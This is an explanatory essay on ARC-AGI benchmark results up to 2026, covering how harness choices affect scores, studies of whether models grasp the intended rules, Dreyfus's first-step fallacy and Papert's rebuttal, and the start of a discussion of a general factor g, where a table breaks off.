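| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |

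The rows are only roughly comparable because they come from different hidden test sets and because competition entries must run on much less computing power than commercial models.

For several years, the leading entries searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The large gains came with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem in text before they answer. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models without this step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

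People find ARC-AGI-2 harder too. An average task takes them about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation tested more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every task was solvable. It describes the tasks as 100 per cent solvable by humans, which does not mean that a typical person solves them all. Even on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which are somewhat easier than the private ones, people averaged 64 per cent.

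### New puzzles in a familiar format

Hiding the test puzzles prevents a model from memorising them, but not from training on many similar ones. The foundation's paper describes how a developer could do this. A model invents puzzles and attempts them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the hidden puzzles may closely resemble puzzles in the training data, which is a form of train-test overlap.

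The foundation believes something like this has happened with the leading models, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt never mentioned ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the standard ARC-AGI colour codes.

Beger and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 relied on the puzzles' usual format by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", without changing the puzzles themselves. On ARC-AGI-1, the model kept most of its accuracy, scoring 63 and 67 per cent in two runs, down from 77 and 81. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 17 and 13 per cent, down from 23 in both runs. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, but punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process than digits, so training on ARC puzzles may not explain all of it.

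### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the controls do or how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports 135 games.

The foundation set up its own studio to design the games. Each game has at least six levels, with an easy first level that works as a tutorial, and the designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable symbols. They ran a million steps of random play to check that luck would not beat the later levels. They also checked for novelty by asking whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games were probably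 too similar.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, then, as The Decoder explains, the system's score for that level is

min[1, (h/a)²].

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

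At the launch, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. In September ARC Prize described it as the median among players who completed the level. The choice matters because the score is the square of the ratio between the baseline and the number of actions the system takes. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player 14, a system that needs 28 scores 13 per cent on the first baseline and 25 per cent on the second. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25 to 0.50 per cent between the March version of the foundation's paper and the April revision. Such a switch in baseline could produce a change of about that size.

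Even so, 0.50 per cent was the best score of any leading model at the release. The results then rose quickly:

- GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5, according to Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter commentary.
- GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July.
- Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent later the same month, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports.
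- GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave Astra's September results as the current ones.

### How one model scored both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

Astra's two scores come from two different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model each new frame of the game, sends the model's moves to the game, and controls how much of the past is still available to the model.

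OpenAI drew attention to this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises older material. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

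In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

In an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a harness that people had written for that game, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. The harness contained part of the solution, whereas compaction and retained reasoning contain no information about any game and only let the model use what it has already worked out.

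ARC Prize now reports both conditions. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter uses the developer's own tools for keeping and summarising reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
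| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on how much the model reasons before each move, although the lowest score came at low effort rather than at none. With the Provider Adapter, effort makes hardly any difference, plausibly because a model that keeps its earlier conclusions has little left to work out at each move.

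Astra's score of 62.7 per cent is the one to compare with other models' scores, because the Standard harness gives every model the same interface. Its 99.9 per cent is better evidence of what Astra can do in the form customers use. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared that 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

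The Provider Adapter seems the fairer condition for comparison with people in one respect, since human players also remember their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median excludes players who did not finish the level, so it is a stricter standard than the average tester's performance. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent.

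ARC Prize concludes that Astra surpassed people in action efficiency, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games are small, respond to each action in a fixed way, and have definite goals.

### Did correct answers rest on the intended rule?

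A correct grid does not show which rule produced it. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied this using ConceptARC, a set of simpler tasks. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) had introduced the set partly because the original ARC puzzles might be too hard to reveal progress. Its tasks cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with 30 test grids for each.

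Beger and colleagues gave the 480 test grids to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for both the answer and the rule behind it. They sorted the rules by hand into three groups. Intended rules use the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind. Unintended rules fit the examples but use something else, such as the order of the colour codes. The remaining rules do not fit the examples. The human answers and rules come from the 2023 study. The table shows the models' results with text input and access to Python.

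| Solver | Correct grids | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 was about as accurate as people but relied on unintended rules far more often. The human figures are incomplete, because almost a fifth of the rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If those rules resembled the others, about 91 per cent of people's correct answers rested on the intended rule. If none of them was an intended rule, the share would be 74 per cent, hardly different from o3's.

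An unintended rule can correctly describe the examples and still fail on the test grid. According to the published figures, 15.8 per cent of o3's answers combined an unintended rule with a right grid and 12.7 per cent combined one with a wrong grid, so its unintended rules led to the right grid only 55 per cent of the time. Its intended rules did so 96 per cent of the time. The shortcuts therefore lowered its accuracy on the test itself, even without a change in the kind of puzzle.

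A model may not have used its stated rule to reach its answer, although Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid the model produced in more than 90 per cent of cases. The comparison also gave people pictures and the models digits, so the digits could not have misled the people. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts as the models.

Accuracy fell sharply when the models received pictures instead. With Python, o3 got 29.2 per cent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the tasks. Without Python, it got 5.6 per cent of the grids right. Many of its errors came from misreading the picture, so grid accuracy here underestimates how well it identified the rules.

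### Newer models and other uses of a rule

Nobody appears to have repeated this sorting of rules with models from 2026. The closest follow-up comes from the same group. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Besides producing the usual grid, each model had to use the rule in five other ways:

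- write a program that carries it out;
- judge which of five new examples follow it;
- make up a new example;
- repair an example that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

The models got 63 to 89 per cent of the ordinary grids right, but passed all five other tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of tasks. They passed all five on 1 to 8 per cent of the 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote by hand.

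Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a solver that passes each of five independent tests 85 per cent of the time passes all five only 44 per cent of the time. To check how much the variety of tests mattered, Beger, Yi and Mitchell retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed every test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent when the same test was repeated five times. Repetition alone would therefore have exposed most of these failures, which suggests unreliability more than a failure to grasp the rule.

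They also report that models contradict their own rules. The important finding is that models sometimes wrote a correct program and still gave a wrong answer elsewhere. In those cases, the answer agreed with the program only 21 per cent of the time, but low agreement is expected because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The study had no human participants for the five tests, so how often people would make such mistakes is unknown. The researchers also mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort.

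In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested consistency more directly by generating 1,600 new tasks for the 16 concepts. Each task had three examples and ten test grids instead of three. The best of the openly available models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of tasks but all ten in only 23 per cent. These two shares would have been close if the model had understood each rule either completely or not at all. In 69 per cent of tasks, at least one of the models solved all ten grids, so ambiguous puzzles cannot explain most of the gap.

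Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represented the tasks internally. Tasks that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had similar representations even when the puzzles looked different. In Qwen3.5-27B, two tasks with the same operation were closer together than two with different operations up to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When tasks were grouped by the 16 concepts instead, the figure at the same layer was 64.5 per cent. The models have apparently formed some abstractions, though not quite the ones the designers intended. It is unknown whether the models use these abstractions to produce their answers, because the researchers did not alter the representations and check the effect.

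### Two readings of the record

Each new version of ARC-AGI exposed a weakness in systems that had done well on the previous one. A preview of o3 scored 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, but the released model scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A sceptic could argue that the high scores never reflected a general ability to learn, because such an ability would have carried over to the next version.

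The low starting scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the earlier gains were narrow. The foundation designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so a new version would start with low scores even if models had become much more general since the last one, as long as the designers could still find something the models did badly. The low scores do show that models still had such weaknesses. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness also lowered some of the early scores.

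The more optimistic reading relies on the speed of the gains. Systems took about five years to reach 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 16 months to pass 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score under the Standard harness rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in less than six months. If models were getting better at learning unfamiliar tasks in general, we would expect them to reach high scores on each new set of tasks sooner than on the one before.

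One would expect the same if developers were getting faster at training models for newly published formats. Claude Opus 5 was developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder reports that it improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type. But this is a single private test, and it cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

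The squared score also exaggerates the speed of progress. If a model goes from needing four times as many actions as people to needing the same number, its score rises from 6 to 100 per cent. Squaring probably accounts for only a small part of the recent rise, because ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people.

The strongest support for the optimistic reading is Astra's efficiency. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would still need many more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. Astra instead needed about half as many as the median person. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls this a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments.

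Action counts measure only one part of Chollet's ratio, the experience a system needs within a game. They leave out what the system brought to the game, including any training on similar ones. People also bring a lifetime of experience, but it doesn't include millions of practice puzzles in the same format. Astra clearly learns these games quickly, but whether it is an efficient learner in Chollet's full sense depends on training data that OpenAI has not published.

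## Dreyfus's objection to counting narrow success as progress

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for almost fifty years that researchers were too quick to treat success on limited tasks as progress towards a general ability. The same dispute now arises over whether a high ARC-AGI score shows progress towards general intelligence. Dreyfus first aimed his argument at programs made of hand-written rules, and parts of it apply less well to systems that learn from examples.

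### The first-step fallacy

The name comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who organised the first international conference on machine translation at MIT in 1952. His experience convinced him that machines could translate well only when the material was simple or people had adapted it for the machine. He extended the point to the hope that computers would match human intelligence, and called the mistake the "fallacy of the first step", because the distance from not doing something at all to doing it badly is usually much shorter than from doing it badly to doing it well.

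Dreyfus took up the term, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his 2012 definition. The fallacy is the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI" since their earliest work, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

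White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, quotes nearly the same comparison from a 2007 article. In that article, Dreyfus also complained that nobody connected with a robot project involving the philosopher Daniel Dennett had published an account of why it failed. He evidently did not think giving a machine a body was enough to avoid the fallacy.

The monkey does get closer to the moon by climbing a tree, but a 20-metre tree takes it only about one twenty-millionth of the way. Its progress looks steady until it reaches the top and can climb no further, so a rising score is not enough to answer the objection. The comparison is persuasive, however, only because we know how people reached the moon, and that they did not climb there. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what leads to general intelligence, so the comparison illustrates a possible mistake without showing that researchers are making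 it.

Dreyfus did not number his premises, but his texts support a reconstruction like this:

1. Programs have succeeded at tasks for which their designers had already settled what was relevant.
2. General intelligence requires common sense, which includes telling what is relevant in a situation that nobody has prepared.
3. A program can succeed at prepared tasks without common sense.
4. So success at prepared tasks does not establish that more improvements of the same kind will lead to general intelligence.
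5. Human common sense consists largely of skills, which depend on human needs, purposes and bodies and which no set of explicit rules can capture.
6. A machine without anything like those needs, purposes and bodies cannot have common sense.
7. So no series of improvements to such machines leads to general intelligence.

The fourth line is the modest conclusion that early success does not establish a continuous path. The last line is the strong conclusion that there is no path. Someone can accept the first four lines and reject the rest.

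Early success can still be evidence under the modest conclusion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that current methods lead to general intelligence, and that a certain early success had a 90 per cent chance if they do and a 60 per cent chance if they do not. The success should then raise their estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent. Five such successes would raise it to 88 per cent if they were independent, and by less if they all came from the same training data or the same weakness in the tests. Dreyfus in effect thought the 60 per cent chance should be much nearer 90, because he expected easy successes whether or not the methods led to general intelligence.

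Dreyfus often went further than the modest conclusion. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, quotes him as writing that areas of intelligent activity "are discontinuous and that the boundary is near". In 2012 Dreyfus put it more carefully, writing that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or that AI was possible at all. However, in the preface to Dreyfus (1972), *What Computers Can't Do*, the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger quotes him as seeing no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body from parts sufficiently like our own, although Dreyfus denied that a digital computer would be enough.

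### What he thought was missing

One of Dreyfus's examples of relevance was a bet on a horse race. A program might compare the horses' past results, but the winner may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. No programmer can list every such factor in advance, and a program that checked an endless list would never place a bet. Dreyfus held that people notice what matters without going through a list, because they already understand the situation they are in.

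Papert replied that people are not very good at this either. A person who overlooks the goldenrod loses the bet, just as a program would. He accused Dreyfus of proving that machines lack superhuman, infallible intelligence and then treating the result as if it concerned ordinary human intelligence. This rebuts the claim that machines must sometimes fail where a person succeeds. But it leaves open how people ignore nearly everything irrelevant and still do fairly well, an ability that a designer would have to reproduce.

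The obvious approach was to write down what people know. But a rule that one should keep a cup of coffee upright, for example, needs exceptions for cups that are empty or have a lid, and for someone pouring the coffee away. Applying those exceptions takes further knowledge, such as whether the lid is on properly. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) argues that attempts to write out everyday physics keep running into this problem. The rules either need more common sense to interpret them or become so complicated that a child is unlikely to have them in mind.

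The Dreyfus brothers suggest instead that common sense is mostly know-how. A child who plays with water, sand and blocks every day for years may learn what typical liquids and solids do, and how to respond to them, without acquiring a theory of either. The brothers took this idea from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein. If it is right, researchers were looking for principles that do not exist.

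The main programs of the time fitted this diagnosis. SHRDLU, written around 1970 by Terry Winograd at MIT, obeyed typed commands about a small simulated world of blocks. Researchers hoped to make such "microworlds" gradually more realistic and join them together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus reply that everyday understanding is not built from separate pieces like these. Business and theatre, for example, are specialised parts of a shared human world, and people understand either only because they already understand that world. Winograd lost faith in the approach and began to teach Heidegger in his computer science course.

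Dreyfus took slow progress on common sense as a sign of an impassable barrier, but progress could also be slow because the problem was hard yet solvable. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had proposed programs with common sense in 1958. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) accepts the brothers' history as roughly correct, but says that the proposal looked difficult from the start, so he had always thought AI would probably be a hard scientific problem. Oettinger makes a similar point in his preface to the 1972 book.

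### Papert's rebuttal and the moving obstacle

Seymour Papert ran a laboratory at MIT with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Papert's reply to Dreyfus is scornful and often unfair in tone, but he identifies a real weakness in how Dreyfus decided what machines could not do.

Dreyfus had written that no chess program could "play even amateur chess", and had twice told the story of a ten-year-old who beat one. Papert then arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, which beat him easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert replied that if Greenblatt's program was not a significant development, because it was no world champion and did not think like a person, then Dreyfus had no disagreement with researchers who hoped only for ordinary human competence. If it was significant, Papert argued, then Dreyfus's method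 of finding the limits of what programs could do had already failed once, and nobody could tell where else to trust it.

Dreyfus had attributed the weakness of chess programs to a difference in kind between chess and draughts (checkers), but Papert thought the difference was largely one of quantity. He gives about 30 legal moves for a typical position in chess and about 7 in draughts. Looking six moves ahead therefore means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences in chess and 7⁶, or about 118,000, in draughts. A computer would need to be about 6,000 times faster to search chess as deeply as draughts in the same time. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

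Events supported Papert on this point. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. It took forty, but the computer that beat the champion was an ordinary digital one that relied heavily on search.

Chess was not the only misplaced boundary. White sets out how Dreyfus sorted problems into four classes in 1965:

| Class of problem | Examples | Dreyfus's view of machines |
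|---|---|---|
| Association | Looking up words, finding a way through a maze by trial and error | Within reach |
| Simple-formal | Games that a program can calculate out, proofs under explicit rules | Within reach |
| Complex-formal | Chess, Go, patterns whose regularities have yet to be found | Partly within reach |
| Nonformal | Recognising distorted patterns, translating in context, structuring an open problem | Out of reach |

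Corruption tests measure something close to the ability to recognise a distorted pattern by telling its essential features from the rest. Dreyfus considered pattern recognition the most fundamental of the difficulties he discussed, because he thought progress on the others required it. Networks running on digital computers have since surpassed people at Go, and on many kinds of distortion they are more accurate than people who see each picture for a fifth of a second. So digital computers could handle problems in Dreyfus's fourth class, at least as measured by accuracy.

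The common criticism that defenders of Dreyfus choose a new obstacle after every success is only partly fair. *What Computers Can't Do* already had chapters on the body, the situation and human needs in 1972, and the Dreyfus brothers were still writing about the same things in 1988. But the list of tasks thought to require these things changed. Chess was on the list until programs could play it well without any sense of the whole position.

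A defender of the objection can call this a discovery about chess, and may be right. But if the only sign that a task requires common sense is that machines fail at it, no success could count against the objection. Papert's dilemma comes back with each new task unless someone says beforehand which tasks require common sense, and why.

Dreyfus assessed the general state of the field more accurately than his critic Papert. Papert denied that AI was stagnating and compared it with aviation, where the pioneers built whole aeroplanes and later engineers worked on specialised problems, which an outsider might not recognise as progress. Yet by the early 1970s government reviewers in Britain and the United States had judged the field's prospects very poor, and funding fell sharply. Minsky had written in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within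 a generation, but he later told a reporter that it was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

### Many ways to generalise from the same examples

Neural networks seemed to avoid the objection because nobody writes down their rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed networks for that reason, and wrote that their success might show that people also act intelligently without a theory of the world. But Dreyfus and Dreyfus expected the problem of common sense to return in how networks generalise.

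A network has to give suitable answers to inputs it was not trained on, and the training examples alone never determine what those answers should be. The Dreyfus brothers mention the number sequences in intelligence tests. After 1, 2, 4, the next number could be 8 if each number doubles, or 7 if the steps grow by one. Most people share a sense of which continuation is simple and reasonable, and that one is scored as correct.

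More examples narrow the choice of rule without settling it. Suppose each input has ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 possible inputs, and the task is to label each one "yes" or "no". After 1,000 of these have been labelled, 24 remain. There are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways to label them, and each gives a different rule that fits all the examples. For any one of the 24 inputs, half of these rules give "yes" and half give "no". Choosing among the rules therefore requires something other than the examples.

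Designers usually supply that preference. They might build a network so that it treats a cow on the left of a picture like a cow on the right, which excludes a huge number of useless rules. In the brothers' view, the network then displays intelligence that the designer put there for one kind of situation, and it will lack the common sense to adapt when the situation changes. (Chollet makes much the same point when he distinguishes what a system can handle from what its developer foresaw.) They add that if a network generalises in an unexpected way, one can't even say that it has failed to generalise, because it may have generalised by a different definition of "the same type".

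They conclude that a network can learn from its own experience to generalise as people do only if it shares our needs, desires and emotions, and has a humanlike body that can move and get hurt. People find some similarities important because of what they want and what can happen to them. A chair and a tree stump look different, for instance, but to someone with tired legs both are places to sit.

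The mathematics supports the need for some preference among rules, but it does not establish where that preference must come from. The Dreyfus brothers consider designers and human life as possible sources, but do not discuss the enormous amount of text and pictures that people have produced. Those records contain many traces of what people find relevant, and a system could learn from them without having had human experiences such as tiredness. The brothers' closing remark that people are "much more holistic than neural nets" does not rule this out, because the dispute is about whether a network can acquire enough of that human background.

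The evidence is mixed. The network that Lu and colleagues trained relies on shape about as often as people do, even though it has no body. The Dreyfus brothers could answer that its designers supplied this human preference by copying the training schedule from human infancy. The ConceptARC results suggest that a language model can share much of people's sense of which rule is reasonable, although o3 relied on unintended rules far more often than people did.

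The experiment that trained CLIP on photographs alone fits the brothers' argument better. Most people readily see a drawing of a dog and a photograph of one as the same type of thing. CLIP was much less accurate on drawings when trained without them, and larger training sets hardly reduced this relative disadvantage. Its usual success with drawings was therefore weak evidence that it had acquired the human sense of what counts as similar.

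### The network that learned the weather

A story about tanks has long been the standard illustration of this argument. In the version the Dreyfus brothers published in 1992, researchers trained an early network to tell pictures of woods with tanks from pictures of woods without them. Someone eventually noticed that the photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise woods with shadows.

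*Detecting Tanks* points out that the Dreyfus brothers called the story a "legend" in one paper. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story almost verbatim in a book the same year, but dropped that word. Neither text gives a source.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many other versions that contradict one another. In some, the tanks appear on the cloudy day. In one, the army used the tanks in the morning and the photographer took the empty scenes after lunch, so the network learned the angle of the shadows. In Minsky's version, the cause was two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. In other versions, the task is to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies.

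The essay concludes that the event probably never happened. It suggests that the story began in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference whether a network trained on pictures of tanks might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones. According to the essay, the researchers had assembled their pictures in a way that avoided the problem. People retelling the story seem to have turned Fredkin's question into a finding.

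A similar story, about a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, has a real source, but the researchers deliberately trained that classifier badly to test whether people would spot the fault.

The argument does not need either story, since researchers have documented real cases, such as the pneumonia detector that used a metal token to identify the hospital. People can find this kind of error by testing on new data and often reduce it by changing the training data. The legend obscures this because it is usually told to show that the network was mindless. When a network relies on a shortcut, its high score does not establish that it has the intended ability, but a network might still be able to acquire that ability.

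### Mitchell's restatement

In 2021, Mitchell, whose group later studied the ConceptARC rules, applied the idea of the first-step fallacy to deep learning. She lists successes that the press or developers had described as steps towards general AI: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3. The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises the fallacy as the idea that progress in a particular domain is ultimately progress towards general AI.

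She also explains why people keep making this mistake. They tend to judge difficulty by what is difficult for them, so a machine that plays Go looks more advanced than one that can cross a busy pavement. Test names can also mislead them. When a system outscored people on a "reading comprehension" test, headlines said computers were better than people at reading, although the test covered a very limited form of reading and systems could use statistical shortcuts to raise their scores.

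Computing power may have added to the illusion. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks steadily improving hardware let researchers keep believing they were making progress with a mistaken idea of the mind. This is the reverse of Papert's complaint that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. More computing power can remove an obstacle, as it did in chess, or delay researchers in noticing one, and scores can rise in either case.

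Like Dreyfus, Mitchell identifies common sense as the main obstacle, and she thinks human intelligence may not be separable from emotion and a body. But she draws a weaker conclusion, leaving open whether more data and larger networks would produce understanding. She recommends studying how young children acquire basic knowledge of objects, space and other people. She therefore mostly defends the modest conclusion, and she wrote after large language models had begun to look like a counterexample.

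Some of her evidence is out of date. She opened with the failure of self-driving cars to arrive by 2020. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, although unusual events such as the San Francisco power cut can still stop them. She also wrote that deep-learning systems often could not apply what they had learned to new situations. This still describes some failures in the field, but no longer the leading systems in general.

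A defender of Dreyfus today can say that language models reproduce the common sense of the people who wrote their training text, and that those people had bodies and purposes. This account is plausible. But if it is right, a machine doesn't need a body of its own to have common sense, and the sixth line of the argument is false as it stands. The defender can still make the narrower claim that common sense acquired this way will fail in situations that people have not written about or pictured.

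### Which premises the evidence weakens

Dreyfus's claim about digital computers has held up worse than any of his others. He had already noted in his 1972 book that a digital machine can imitate any analogue one whose output is a precise mathematical function of its input. A trained neural network is such a function, so an ordinary computer can run it. The contrast between digital machines and brain-like ones therefore could not support as much of his argument as he wanted. White reads him more generously, as having foreseen a different kind of machine that works more like people do, and suggests machine learning as an example.

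Dreyfus's doubts about explicit rules have held up much better. Researchers never managed to write common sense down as rules. Systems now answer everyday questions well, but they learned to do so from examples, and their developers cannot state the rules the systems follow. The success of deep learning therefore supports Dreyfus against the Minsky of the 1960s, although it counts against his pessimism about what computers would achieve.

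Plenty of evidence also shows that a system can score well without the understanding people infer from its score. KataGo, for example, played Go at a superhuman level for years with a flaw that amateurs can learn to exploit. But this evidence supports only the modest conclusion that a high score doesn't prove progress toward general ability, which leaves open whether there was any. People have blind spots too, and we don't conclude from optical illusions that human vision was never a step toward general ability.

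The premise about prepared tasks has changed most. The programs of 1965 each did one thing, and their designers had decided what counted as relevant. A single model can now translate, write programs and describe pictures, and it can work out the aim of small games without instructions, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. This is harder to call a first step in Bar-Hillel's sense, because his point concerned the distance between doing something badly and doing it well, and machines now do many of these things well, including translation. However, the games' designers still gave them definite goals and simple rules, so success at them does not show whether a model can handle most situations that nobody has prepared for it.

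The claim that common sense requires needs and a body is the least settled. The performance of language models makes the claim unlikely to hold for conversation, programming and much abstract reasoning. Written records are probably a poorer substitute for experience in tasks that depend on handling objects and moving among people, so robots may need a lot of practice of their own. Even then, they might need a body only to collect data, without needing to feel hunger or pain.

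### What would count against the objection

No experiment could refute the modest conclusion, because it concerns what logically follows from early success. But it would matter less if success on limited tasks regularly predicted success on tasks the system was not prepared for.

The claims about common sense can be tested more directly. Researchers could remove a domain from a system's training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings, and then write problems in that domain where several rules fit the examples. They would give the same problems to people and record how often two people choose the same rule. If people agree with one another on 90 per cent of the problems, and a system with no body agrees with people about as often, then that sort of common sense does not require a body. Success in a single domain would not be enough, since related material in the training data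 might explain it. Success across many removed domains would be hard for a defender of the strong conclusion to explain.

Dreyfus's objection would gain support if agreement with people collapsed whenever a domain was missing from the training data, and training on much more data from other domains did not restore it. That would mean the system's common sense was limited to the domains in its examples. The experiment with drawings found something like this for one kind of shift and one kind of model, but it provides little evidence about much larger models that reason before they answer.

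To avoid a repeat of the chess dispute, defenders of the objection would have to say, before anyone runs the systems, which tasks count and how well a machine must do to change their minds. The optimists should also say in advance what results would change theirs, since they can always blame a failure on too little data or computing power. When Papert asked in 1968 how much progress would be enough to refute Dreyfus, he did not say how little would have refuted his own view.

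## Whether gains on separate tasks reflect a general ability

Dreyfus and Papert argued mostly about single tasks, such as chess. Researchers can now compare many models on many tests. The scores usually rise together, but it is unclear why.

Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single variable, general intelligence or g, contributed to all the scores. A general factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation among people. Psychologists still disagree about whether one ability causes the pattern.

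### How to extract a general factor

A common method is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from one model to another. Here is an invented example with three models and three tests.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Coding | Standardised scores | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 20% | −1.00, −1.15, −1.00 | −1.83 |
| B | 50% | 70% | 60% | 0.00, 0.58, 1.00 | 0.91 |
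| C | 70% | 70% | 40% | 1.00, 0.58, 0.00 | 0.91 |

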